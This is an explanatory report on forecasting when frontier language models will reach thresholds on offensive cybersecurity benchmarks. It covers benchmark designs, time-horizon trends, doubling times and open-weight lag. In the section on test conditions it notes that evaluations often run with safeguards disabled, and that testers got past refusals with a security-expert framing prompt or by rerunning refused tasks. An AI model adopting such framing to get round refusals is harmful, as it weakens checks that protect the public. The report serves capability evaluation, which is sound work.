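# What could speed or slow progress on offensive cybersecurity benchmarks for frontier language models

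## What cyber benchmarks measure and when a threshold counts as reached

An offensive cybersecurity benchmark is a set of tasks that tests whether a language model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems set up for testing. The model writes commands, and software called the agent program or scaffold runs them, returns the output and lets the model try again until it succeeds or its budget runs out. AI developers, government institutes and security companies run these tests on new models to judge how dangerous the models would be if attackers used them.

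A forecaster may want to know in which month a model will first solve a certain simulated network, or how many months a pause in training would delay that. Both questions need a threshold date, which is the date a model first reaches a stated score under stated test conditions. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) argue that a benchmark score depends on the test protocol as well as on the model. If they are right, whether a model reaches a threshold can depend on how the tester set up the run. Most of these researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body behind several of the tests below.

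### Four kinds of test

The most compact kind of test is the capture-the-flag task (CTF), a self-contained security puzzle borrowed from competitions between human teams. The solver has to recover a hidden string, the flag, which proves the break-in. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) took 40 professional-level tasks from four such competitions, in areas such as cryptography, web security and forensics. The model receives a short description, some starter files and a Linux machine on which it can run commands. Some tasks add a server to attack, which holds the real flag, while the files the model can read contain a dummy. A program checks for the correct string and gives 1 or 0. The Stanford team also wrote a working solution for every task to make sure it could be solved, and recorded how long the fastest human team had needed, which ranged from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours.

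This all-or-nothing scoring is standard. *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) reviewed 19 papers and found that all reported a yes-or-no success rate. Six also tracked progress through smaller steps, but the field had no common definition of a step, so partial scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare.

A CTF author invents the weakness. In tests of vulnerability reproduction, the weakness is one that real software once had. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, assembled 1,507 such flaws from 188 software projects, all found by a Google service that continuously feeds programs unusual inputs to see what breaks. In the main version of the test the model receives the code as it stood before the repair, a runnable copy of the program and a description of the flaw, typically about 24 words long. The code typically runs to nearly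 400,000 lines. The model must produce an input that sets off the flaw, and the testers run that input on the program before and after the repair. If the old version crashes and the repaired one does not, the model has reproduced the right flaw. (An input that crashes the repaired version also counts, under a separate heading, since it points to a different flaw or an incomplete repair.)

CyberGym has four difficulty levels. At level 0, the model gets only the code and may look for any flaw. Level 1 adds a description of a specific flaw, level 2 adds a record of where the program crashed, and level 3 adds the repair. A CyberGym score is therefore hard to interpret without its level.

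Unlike either of these formats, a cyber range requires a long operation across many machines. The model must carry out an attack of many steps on a simulated network. AISI's range The Last Ones represents a corporate network of about 20 machines in four segments. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and must gain full control of it. The scoring records how many steps the model completes and whether it completes the whole chain, but the model is told only whether it has finished.

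AISI deliberately builds vulnerabilities into its test networks, or ranges. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* acknowledges that these ranges have no active defenders or defensive tools, and that the model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm.

The hardest kind of benchmark to build gives the model an open-ended goal on real software with no planted flaw. *FrontierCyber*, from Irregular, a company that tests AI models for offensive capability, uses targets that include physical phones, databases and hosted services with their usual defences in place. The model starts with a fixed set of access, tools, information and budget. It is given one objective, such as reading a protected file, and no hint about where to look. A hidden flag or marker value appears only once the model has achieved the objective. Some challenges use older software with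 an already public flaw, and Irregular labels those separately.

This design makes a threshold such as "90% of challenges" harder to interpret, because some of the remaining 10% may have no solution. Whoever writes a CTF challenge knows that a solution exists and roughly how hard it is, but nobody knows either for certain when the target is a current phone. Irregular therefore estimates the difficulty beforehand, sorts the challenges into bands from Easy to Elite, and revises its estimates after experts have read through the runs.

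These formats overlap. AISI's newer range, Zero Energy, is a simulated company network, but its builders did not plant an attack path through it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists its protections as single sign-on, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automated protection on the machines. A model succeeds by recovering a single item, an administrator's password hash.

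The date when models reach a threshold in one benchmark format is a poor guide to when they will reach it in another. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, which introduces a private benchmark of multi-stage attacks, reports that models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to carry them out in sequence or recover from their own mistakes.

### Success rate, pass@k and time horizon

The success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, averaged over the tasks. Pass@k is the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in k attempts. The two can differ enormously. Suppose one model solves half the tasks every time and never solves the others, while a second model has an even chance on every task. Both have a success rate of 50%. After ten attempts the first model still has a pass@10 of 50%, and the second is expected to reach about 99.9%, because the chance of ten failures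 in a row is 0.5 to the tenth power. (This assumes that the attempts are independent.)

Pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, is the better measure for an attacker who can retry freely, while the success rate is better for one who gets a single chance before being detected. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports both an average success rate for its multi-stage scenarios and the number of scenarios solved at least once. A report that a model has "solved" a range may mean that it succeeded once in ten runs or in all ten, which are different thresholds reached at different dates.

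Both measures stop being useful at saturation, when the best models solve nearly every task and the benchmark no longer separates them. Both also depend on the mix of easy and hard tasks. The time horizon, an attempt at a more general scale, is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, defined it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

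To compute it, the researchers first time skilled people on each task. They then run the model on the same tasks, about eight times each, and plot its success against the human time. Success falls as tasks get longer, and they fit an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the fall:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here p is the chance of success, t is the geometric mean of the times that successful humans took on the task, and h and β are estimated from the fit. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h = 60 minutes and β = 1, with natural logarithms, the curve gives 50% at one-hour tasks, 80% at 15-minute tasks and 20% at four-hour tasks, so the 80% horizon is 15 minutes. With β = 2, the 80% horizon would be 30 minutes, but the 50% horizon would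 still be an hour. Forecasters therefore have to state whether they mean the 50% or the 80% horizon.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* applies the method to self-contained cyber tasks, using an 80% success rate. A horizon of 16 minutes means that a model limited to 2.5 million tokens per task (a token is a word or a piece of one) would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes, but only if those tasks resemble the ones in the suite. AISI timed experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. The suite also has just six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest is 12 hours. If a model solves all of them, the results don't show its success rate falling as tasks get longer, so its horizon becomes a guess about tasks that nobody has built.

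### The conditions that give a threshold a date

Five things have to be fixed before "a model reaches X%" refers to any particular day.

- The task set, including its version. AISI sometimes reports on 70 of its 96 narrow tasks so that it can compare new models with old ones. For FrontierCyber even the version is not enough: Irregular warns against comparing a June run with a September run on the same set, since a flaw may have become public in between and made the challenge easier.
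- The token budget, which is the most text, counted in tokens, that a model may read and write in one attempt. AISI has run its narrow tasks at both 2.5 million and 50 million tokens, and its ranges at up to 100 million. AISI keeps the low cap for its horizons because it makes models comparable over time, and accepts that this understates what they can do.
- The agent program and its tools. Zhang and colleagues tried four variants on Cybench, among them one with web search and one with a fuller terminal. Programs also differ in what happens when the model's working memory fills up. McFadyen and colleagues had the model replace its earlier turns with a summary, which lets a run continue far longer.
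- The number of attempts, and what counts as one. The Cybench team reported some results from a single attempt and others from the best of three. Within one attempt a model may also be free to submit several answers and to hear whether each is right. In their main experiment, on tasks outside security, McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions and tested the effect of such feedback separately.
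- Whether the model's refusals are switched off. Developers train models to decline some security requests and may add filters on top. The main experiments in *ExploitGym*, a benchmark on turning vulnerabilities into working attacks, ran with safeguards disabled in order to measure the limit of capability, and so did the tests on Zero Energy. Other testers have worked around refusals more informally. The Cybench prompt told the model that it was a security expert doing a challenge, and AISI simply repeated the tasks that one open model had refused. A score with safeguards off measures what the model can do, which may be well above what a member of the public could get from it.

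A forecast could put a date on a threshold such as an average success rate of 90% on AISI's 71 CTF tasks, over five attempts of 50 million tokens each, using a specified, simple agent program and with safeguards off. The 90% is invented for illustration, but the other figures match a set-up that AISI has used.

Official danger thresholds are much less precisely defined than this. OpenAI places a model at its "Critical" cyber level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI does not define "many" or "hardened" numerically. When a company declares that a model has crossed such a threshold therefore depends on its judgement, with benchmark scores as part of the evidence, and forecasting the date partly means forecasting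 how cautious the company will be.

### Three dates that forecasts confuse

Even when a threshold is fully specified, the date it is reached can mean the day a model that could reach the score first exists, the day someone runs the test, or the day the result becomes public.

A model may be able to pass a test before anyone runs it or publishes the result, as happened with AISI's Zero Energy range. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra passed when AISI tested it between 10 and 13 November 2026. OpenAI launched the model in the middle of that month, and the result came out on 1 December, about two and a half weeks after the test. The capability existed before the test, though it is unknown how long before, because the earlier GPT-6 Astra also passed once AISI tried it. No model could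 have recorded a score until AISI finished building the range, which took five months.

Trend charts usually need a single date per model. Kwa and colleagues use the day the developer publicly announced it. This is a sensible convention, but it dates the capability too late, since a model exists inside the company before the announcement. It can also date the capability too early, because a later version with the same name may be more capable. AISI received a newer checkpoint (a later saved state) of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview after its first round of tests, and notes that it did better than the earlier one.

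The distinction matters most for delays. A pause in training can delay the development of a capable model, while a restricted release may delay only outside testing or the publication of its results. In a forecast question that resolves on a published result, all of these look like the same delay.

### Candidate factors and how to test them

The table lists the factors that could change when a threshold is reached. Several are part of elicitation, the effort to get the best performance out of a given model. Training compute and security training change the model itself.

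| Factor | What varies | Kind of study that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The amount of computation used to make the model | Fitted trends and statistical forecasts across many models |
| Token budget | How much text the model may read and write per attempt | Controlled experiments with the same model and tasks at several budgets |
| Tools and agent programs | The software around the model | Controlled experiments that add or remove one component |
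| Security training | Post-training (after the first large run on text) on security tasks | Comparison of a model before and after the training, on tasks it has not seen |
| Test design | Planted flaws, defences, hints, feedback | Tests of the same models on different versions or kinds of benchmark |
| Delays | Paused training, restricted access, late testing or publication | Case reports that date each event |

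## Trends in the length of cyber tasks that models complete

Researchers turn time horizons into a trend by plotting each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitting an exponential curve:

$$h(d) = h_0 \cdot 2^{\,d/D}$$

Here d is the number of months since a chosen starting date, h₀ is the horizon on that date, and D is the doubling time, the number of months the best models' horizon takes to double. Three groups have published fits of this kind for offensive security. Their latest doubling times are all close to five months, but their horizons for leading models range from a few minutes to more than three hours.

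### Two studies on public benchmarks

*AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) made the first fit, applying METR's method to 552 security tasks in five sets. Peters, a software engineer, funded the work himself. Two sets covered tasks that take seconds or minutes: 200 terminal exercises, which he wrote, and 162 exercises in turning a plain-English instruction into a command. The other three sets were CTFs, with 100 beginner tasks, 50 tasks from university competitions and the 40 tasks of Cybench.

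He gave nine models one attempt at each task, with a limit of 15 or 25 actions on the CTFs. He fitted the trend to seven of them, from GPT-2 (November 2019) to Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025). Their 50% horizon doubled roughly every five months, and the best models of mid-2025 had a horizon of about six minutes.

The curve fits the seven points closely, with an R² of 0.94 (1 would be a perfect fit), but the points are not very reliable. GPT-2 and GPT-3 can only continue a text, so Peters entered zero for them on every CTF. The fit includes no models released between March 2022 and June 2024. Only Cybench had times from real competitions, and Peters estimated most of the rest with help from an AI model. The small model o4-mini also did slightly better than the larger o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Peters attributes this to chance, since each model had only one try.

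In November 2025 Peters added another criticism of his own study, that all its data on long tasks came from CTFs, which cover a narrow part of offensive work. He and Jack Payne were by then preparing a larger version, work that led to Lyptus Research, a non-profit group in Australia. The new study cost about $70,000, according to his account in *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering* on the funding platform Manifund. About $10,000 of that went to the security experts who took part.

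Lyptus used 291 tasks and had ten security professionals calibrate the time estimates. It kept the five earlier benchmarks and added CyberGym and CVE-Bench, which uses web applications with known flaws. *Import AI 452* (Clark, 2026) lists 15 models, from GPT-2 to early 2026 releases, and quotes the main results. The horizon doubled every 9.8 months across frontier models since 2019, and every 5.7 months across those since 2024. GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 had 50% horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours. These horizons are above both fitted trends, so by early 2026 even the faster trend was too low.

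Peters found a doubling time of five months with a fit that starts in 2019. Over the same period, Lyptus found 9.8 months, about twice as long. Lyptus's other estimate, 5.7 months, is close to Peters's but covers a different period, so it does not replicate that result.

Most of the disagreement probably comes from the oldest models. If the horizon was six minutes in June 2025 and had doubled every five months, GPT-2's horizon would have been about a thirtieth of a second, shorter than any task in the study. Lyptus's horizon for GPT-2 was 30 seconds, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Growth from 30 seconds to a little over three hours takes about eight and a half doublings, or one about every nine months. The long-run pace therefore depends heavily on how a tester scores models that could barely use a terminal.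 For a forecast of the next year or two, I would give little weight to results from before 2024 in either fit.

### AISI's estimates and its 80% standard

AISI measures the length of cyber tasks that models complete with its own narrow tasks instead of public ones. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, which is growth by a factor of 2.8 in a year. In February 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for models since late 2024, or a factor of 5.9 in a year. Eastern Eye's *3 steps businesses must take to avoid AI cyberattacks*, about a letter from ministers in April 2026, gave a rounder figure of roughly four months, which would mean a factor of 8.

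AISI reads off the horizon at 80% success, a more demanding standard than the 50% of the other two studies. In the logistic curve from the previous section, the two horizons are linked by

$$h_{80} = h_{50}\cdot 4^{-1/\beta}$$

If β, the steepness of the curve, is the same for every model, the 80% horizon is a constant fraction of the 50% horizon, and both have the same doubling time. AISI's November estimate fits this, with a doubling time of 8 months at either standard. If success rates fall more or less steeply with task length for newer models than for older ones, the two doubling times will differ.

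The cap of 2.5 million tokens per task may slow the measured growth in horizons as well as lower the horizons themselves. AISI notes that recent models benefit disproportionately from higher limits, so a fixed low cap would hold back the newest models most. But AISI cannot simply lift the cap, because success rates then become so high that it can no longer calculate a horizon.

The fit depends on a handful of models, so AISI tested how much each one matters by refitting the curve with one model left out at a time. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model accounts for the result. AISI ran this test before adding the two spring 2026 models discussed below. The test does not check for other sources of error. Every refit includes the same six tasks of eight hours or more, for which AISI has only a few human timings. If those tasks suit language models unusually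 well, leaving out a model will not reveal it.

AISI also calculated a doubling time from METR's software engineering results, using the same 80% standard, and got 4.2 months for the period since late 2024. This is some evidence that the pace is not peculiar to AISI's tasks. It is weaker evidence about security in particular, because both data sets include models from most of the same companies, and anything that makes those models better at programming probably helps with both kinds of task.

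### Why similar doubling times go with different horizons

| | Peters | Lyptus | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success standard | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Human times | Winning teams' times for Cybench, mostly AI-assisted estimates elsewhere | Estimates calibrated by ten professionals | Timed experts for over a third of tasks, expert estimates for the rest |
| Budget per task | 15 or 25 actions on CTFs | 2 million tokens | 2.5 million tokens |
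| Example of a horizon | 6 minutes, best models of mid-2025 | 3.1 hours, GPT-5.3 Codex | 16 minutes, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Latest doubling time | About 5 months, since 2019 | 5.7 months, since 2024 | 4.7 months, since late 2024 |

Most of the apparent rise in horizons, from six minutes in June 2025 to three hours in February 2026, must come from differences between the studies. A real rise of that size would mean five doublings in eight months, or one every seven weeks, which is far faster than any of the three fits.

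The human times are one such difference, because Cybench uses those of the winning teams and a typical professional would need longer. When a reader on the forum LessWrong raised this, Peters agreed that it could explain much of why his horizons were so short, because he had also used those times as anchors for his other estimates. METR's horizon for software tasks was then about an hour, ten times his figure. His second explanation is that attacks give little feedback and a single wrong step can ruin them, while a programmer can usually debug.

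The measured horizon also depends on the budget. The Decoder reports that Lyptus got a horizon more than three times as long from the same model, GPT-5.3 Codex, when it used a larger budget.

Proportional errors in the human times do not change the estimated doubling time. If all the human times in a study are too short by a factor of three, every model's horizon is too short by the same factor, and on a logarithmic scale the trend line moves down but keeps its slope. If the factor grows with task length, the slope changes. For example, if the recorded time rises only as the 0.8th power of the true time, because the best teams save proportionally more time on hard problems, a true doubling time of 5 months will appear as 6.25 months.

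Doubling times also depend on how steeply success falls with task length. Suppose a new model raises the success rate on tasks of a fixed length from 50% to 60%. If the curve's slope, β, is 1, the model's 50% horizon grows by half. If β is 0.1, which makes the curve almost flat, the same improvement multiplies the horizon by 58. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), a study of AI on ordinary office tasks, warns about this effect. It reports doubling times of 2.4 and 1.6 months, but Clark quotes its finding that the curve on those tasks is "surprisingly flat", and the projected gains in success are gradual. A shorter doubling time on one suite therefore doesn't necessarily mean faster progress than on another, unless the curves are similarly steep.

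### The spring 2026 models and the ceiling of the test

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above both of AISI's trend lines. It is very hard to say how far above, because under the 2.5-million-token cap Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them. GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap.

A near-perfect record is compatible with a wide range of horizons. For example, if a model's true success rate on 12-hour tasks is 97% or 99% and β is 1 or 2 (all invented numbers), the logistic curve puts its 80% horizon anywhere from 34 to 297 hours. That range covers about three doublings, or nearly 15 months of progress at AISI's February pace.

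More attempts would reduce the uncertainty only slowly. Five attempts at each of six such tasks would produce no failures 40% of the time if the true success rate were 97%, and 74% of the time if it were 99%, so a perfect record would be unsurprising at either rate. Results on the shorter tasks help estimate β, but not enough to settle its value. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes AISI's chart, where the newest models have wide bands of uncertainty on an axis that runs up to four days, eight times the length of the longest task.

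Longer tasks would fix this problem but create another. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) points out that there is no prior reason to expect new, longer tasks to keep the same relation between human time and difficulty. A three-day task might be a one-day task with more repetition, or it might need an idea that few people ever have. The trend could therefore change slope just because test builders had started to build different kinds of tasks.

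Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) roughly estimates the size of the jump without using task length. It combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and fits a straight line to the best scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

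The gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had been hard to see because both scored near the maximum on many early benchmarks. Their scores differed more on harder benchmarks such as ExploitGym. Some early comparisons had also used an older checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5.

This only partly confirms AISI's finding, because the index includes AISI's task scores and two sets of results from Lyptus. The index also mostly measures how well models exploit flaws they already know about. Epoch AI is much less sure that Mythos Preview was a large advance in finding new flaws, because spending on the search rose sharply at the same time.

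A jump of 7 months could be a one-time gain, after which progress returns to the old pace, or the first sign of a shorter doubling time, and two points above the trend line are too few to tell which. AISI calculates that adding Mythos Preview to METR's software results shortens the doubling time only from 4.2 to 4 months, which slightly favours a one-time gain or one specific to security. Mythos 5 improved only modestly on cyber benchmarks, but it came out in June 2026, just two months after Mythos Preview, and either explanation would predict a modest gain over so short a time.

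Neither AISI nor Lyptus appears to have published a newer cyber time horizon since May 2026, and AISI's later headline results come from other kinds of test. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described "a significant step up in cyber capability" in December 2026 in response to models solving the Zero Energy range. Solving a range shows that a model passed that test, but it does not add a data point to the time horizon trend. Extrapolations of AISI's trend at the end of 2026 therefore still start from models released in the spring, whose time horizons are not known precisely.

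### How far open-weight models trail

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so a threshold restricted to such models has a later date. To estimate the lag, testers look for the older closed model that performs about as well as the new open one and compare release dates. Lyptus put GLM-5, its most recent open model, 5.7 months behind the closed frontier. (That this equals Lyptus's doubling time since 2024 seems to be a coincidence. It does mean that the open model's horizon would be about half that of a closed model on the trend line.)

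AISI's July 2026 comparison covered two newer open models, with five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well at all four difficulty levels as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it.

On the cyber range The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimates that open models lag by four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it measured for those released between January and September 2025. AISI treats the range result as the weaker evidence because it has so few ranges. It also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

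The method measures only past lags. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had already made their jump when GLM-5.2 came out, and AISI says that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat it. An open model could take a year to match Mythos Preview, regardless of the lag behind Opus 4.6. A forecaster who adds four months to the closed frontier's date is assuming that open models will match the jump as quickly as they matched ordinary progress.

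The comparison also gives the models equal token budgets rather than equal dollar budgets. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. For Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the figures were $12.50 and $0.28. With equal dollar budgets, the open models could make more or longer attempts, and their lag would probably shrink.

### Did reasoning models cause the acceleration?

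A trend fitted only to models' release dates can show how fast the horizon grew and whether the pace changed. Later models also had more training compute, more practice on programming and security tasks, and newer training methods. Because these factors and nearly all others changed along with release date, the fit cannot show how much each contributed to the growth.

The design of a study can rule out some explanations for a trend. AISI used a fixed token cap and a simple agent program, so larger budgets and better software around the model cannot account for its trend, although newer models may make better use of the tokens and software they are given. To separate the remaining causes, researchers need data from outside the trend. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate that 46% of the growth in METR's software horizons came from better algorithms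 and the rest from compute. Researchers could not derive such a split from the three cyber fits alone.

The arrival of reasoning models is a popular and plausible explanation for the faster recent pace, but none of the fits can establish that the acceleration began in late 2024. Developers train these models to work through a problem at length before answering, which could help with attacks that take many steps. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1-preview, in September 2024.

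AISI chose that date as the start of its 4.7-month fit, so the fit cannot also serve as evidence that the pace changed then. Its estimate of 8 months dates from November 2025, when reasoning models had been around for more than a year, and it dropped to 4.7 only three months later. If reasoning alone had set a new pace in late 2024, much of the effect should already have been visible in November. (AISI does not say whether the two estimates start from the same date, and a longer window in the November estimate would weaken this argument.)

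Lyptus's faster fit begins in 2024 and includes Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, neither of which is a reasoning model. The next model on Clark's list is o3, from April 2025. The supposed break falls between those two models and o3, where the study has no data. The seven models in Peters's fit lie close to a single line from 2019 to 2025, with no visible break, although I would not rely on this because of how he had to score the oldest two.

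METR's software data also show an acceleration, with the doubling time for task length falling from 196 days over 2019–2025 to 131 days since 2023, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The faster period starts more than a year before the first reasoning model but also includes the reasoning models of 2025, so these figures don't establish whether reasoning models caused the acceleration.

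Some of the largest gains came later, between models that already reasoned. Peters notes that OpenAI's models went from 40% on CVE-Bench with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 80% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, and from 27% to 76% on an internal set of CTFs. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes a similar jump on a private set of hard tasks, where leading models scored near zero until mid-2025 and about 60% by late autumn.

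Steady growth in the time horizon can look like a sudden jump on hard tasks, because the success rate stays near zero until the horizon approaches the tasks' length. This probably explains only part of Irregular's result. If "near zero" means 5%, a rise to 60% takes almost five doublings of the horizon with β = 1, or about two and a half with β = 2. For that rise to happen in five months, the horizon would have to double every one to two months, far faster than in any of the cyber fits. The agent programs also changed between Irregular's measurements, which may explain some of the gain.

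Reasoning may well have started the acceleration, but it cannot fully explain gains that came a year later. To measure its contribution, someone would have to run the same model on the same cyber tasks with and without reasoning.

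## How a change in one factor moves the expected date

Solving the trend formula from the previous section for time gives the number of months until the best models reach a target horizon:

$$T = D \cdot \log_2\left(\frac{h_{\text{target}}}{h_{\text{now}}}\right)$$

D is the doubling time, and the logarithm is the number of doublings between the present horizon and the target. In an invented example, the best model has a horizon of 3 hours, the target is 48 hours and D is 6 months, slightly longer than the latest cyber estimates. The target is 16 times the present horizon, or four doublings away, so T is 24 months.

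### One-time gains, changes of rate and stops

A one-time gain multiplies the present horizon by a factor m and leaves D unchanged:

$$D \log_2\left(\frac{h_{\text{target}}}{m\,h_{\text{now}}}\right) = D \log_2\left(\frac{h_{\text{target}}}{h_{\text{now}}}\right) - D\log_2 m$$

If a change multiplies the horizon by m, the expected date is D × log₂(m) earlier, where D is the doubling time. The gain doesn't depend on how far off the target is. With a doubling time of six months, an agent program that quadrupled the horizon would save two doublings, or 12 months, and the saving would be the same if the target were 480 hours.

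A shorter doubling time, D, saves time on every remaining doubling. If D falls from 6 months to 4, the saving is 8 months for a target of 48 hours, which is four doublings away. For a target of 192 hours, six doublings away, the saving is 12 months, the same as from the fourfold gain, and for longer targets it is greater.

| Invented scenario | Horizon now | Doubling time | Months to 48 hours | Change |
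|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend continues | 3 hours | 6 months | 24 | none |
| One-time fourfold gain | 12 hours | 6 months | 12 | 12 earlier |
| Shorter doubling time | 3 hours | 4 months | 16 | 8 earlier |
| Both improvements | 12 hours | 4 months | 8 | 16 earlier |
| Full stop of two months | 3 hours | 6 months | 26 | 2 later |

Together, the two improvements save 16 months. This is less than the 20-month sum of their separate savings because the fourfold gain skips two doublings that would take only 8 months at the faster rate.

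Kwa and colleagues calculated how long models would take to progress from the 39-minute horizon of OpenAI's o1 on software tasks to a horizon of one working month (167 hours). This requires about eight doublings, which would take 4.8 years at a doubling time of 218 days. Halving o1's horizon would add only 0.6 years to the estimate, while doubling the doubling time would add 4.8 years.

If all developers stop work for two months, the expected date for reaching any threshold moves back by two months. If they all work at half speed for two months, it moves back by one. If only the leading developer pauses for two months while a rival one month behind keeps working, the rival reaches the threshold first, and the date moves back by only one month.

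A faster rate may also be temporary. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* argues that software horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year after that, and that growth will probably slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable share of compute spending. Kwa and colleagues considered whether training models to act as agents might give a similar one-time boost, but thought it more likely to raise the growth rate. In the invented example, a doubling time that falls to 4 months for eight months and then returns to 6 brings the expected date forward by only 4 months. A forecaster who shortens D therefore also has to specify how long the change will last.

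The formula also assumes that every doubling is equally hard, which may be false. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* recomputed METR's results from 228 software tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming a straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take about 30, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If cyber tasks have a similar flat stretch, a doubling time measured while models were crossing it would be too short to extrapolate. AISI's 16-minute time horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is within the 2-to-30-minute range.

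### Thresholds stated as percentages

Many benchmarks report a success rate instead of a horizon. A success rate cannot keep doubling, but its logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of success, can rise steadily without limit. If the logit rises by r each month, the waiting time is

$$T = \frac{\operatorname{logit}(p_{\text{target}}) - \operatorname{logit}(p_{\text{now}})}{r}, \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

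If a score rises by 0.2 logits a month (an invented rate), it takes about 11 months to go from 50% to 90% and about 12 more to reach 99%.

On tasks of a single length, the rate r equals β × ln 2 / D, where β is the steepness of the success curve and D is the doubling time. Shortening D therefore brings percentage thresholds forward too. A rate of 0.2 per month would correspond to a doubling time of 5 months and a β of about 1.4.

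If scores rise by r logits a month, a one-time gain of g logits brings the expected date forward by g / r months. Testers usually report gains in percentage points, though, and the time a given gain saves depends on the starting score. At 0.2 logits a month, going from 50% to 60% equals about two months of progress, while going from 85% to 95% equals about six.

Unsolvable tasks delay the expected date. If 5% of the tasks are broken or have no solution, a model that scores 50% overall is solving 52.6% of the solvable tasks, and it would have to solve 94.7% of them to score 90%. Going from 50% to 90% then takes about 14 months instead of 11. No model can reach 99%, because the highest possible score is 95%.

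It is hard to tell from scores below about 50% whether faulty tasks will impose a ceiling, because a slightly different curve without one would fit those scores almost as well. In a January note on the limits of its time horizons, METR (2026) says that if faulty tasks held every model to 98%, every model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero. It adds that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length. A forecast that models will reach 99% on a benchmark therefore depends partly on the benchmark's quality.

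### What the trend already contains

A factor moves the expected date only if it grows faster or slower than it did in the past. Suppose a forecaster takes a doubling time from past data and then moves the date earlier because developers will use more training compute next year. This probably counts the same growth twice. Compute also grew during the years the data cover, so a forecast based on that doubling time already includes continued growth in compute.

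Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turn this into a formula for software tasks:

$$\text{future horizon growth} = \frac{\text{past horizon growth}}{\text{past compute growth}} \times \text{future compute growth}$$

If compute keeps growing at its past rate, the formula gives the old trend. If that rate halves, the doubling time doubles, and the 24 months in the invented example become 48.

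Under OpenAI's own spending projections, compute growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, the formula gives 2033 instead of 2029 as the year when models reach a 50% horizon of one month. The 80% horizon reaches one month 7 years later than the simple trend suggests. This delay is longer because the 80% horizon starts further behind, so more of its remaining growth falls in the slow period.

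These delays depend on the contestable assumption that only compute for experiments limits algorithmic progress. If other inputs also drive that progress, slower compute growth causes a shorter delay. Suppose half of horizon growth comes from compute and half from algorithms that improve independently of compute. Halving compute growth then reduces horizon growth by only a quarter, so D rises from 6 months to 8 and the wait from 24 months to 32. The delay is 8 months, compared with 24 under the model of Whitfill and colleagues.

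Some evidence suggests that algorithmic progress depends partly on growth in compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that two changes could account for most measured progress in training efficiency between 2017 and 2023: the switch to the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data. Both improve efficiency more at larger scale. This evidence relies on extrapolation, though, and concerns only the initial large training run on text, whereas much recent progress on agent tasks may come from later training.

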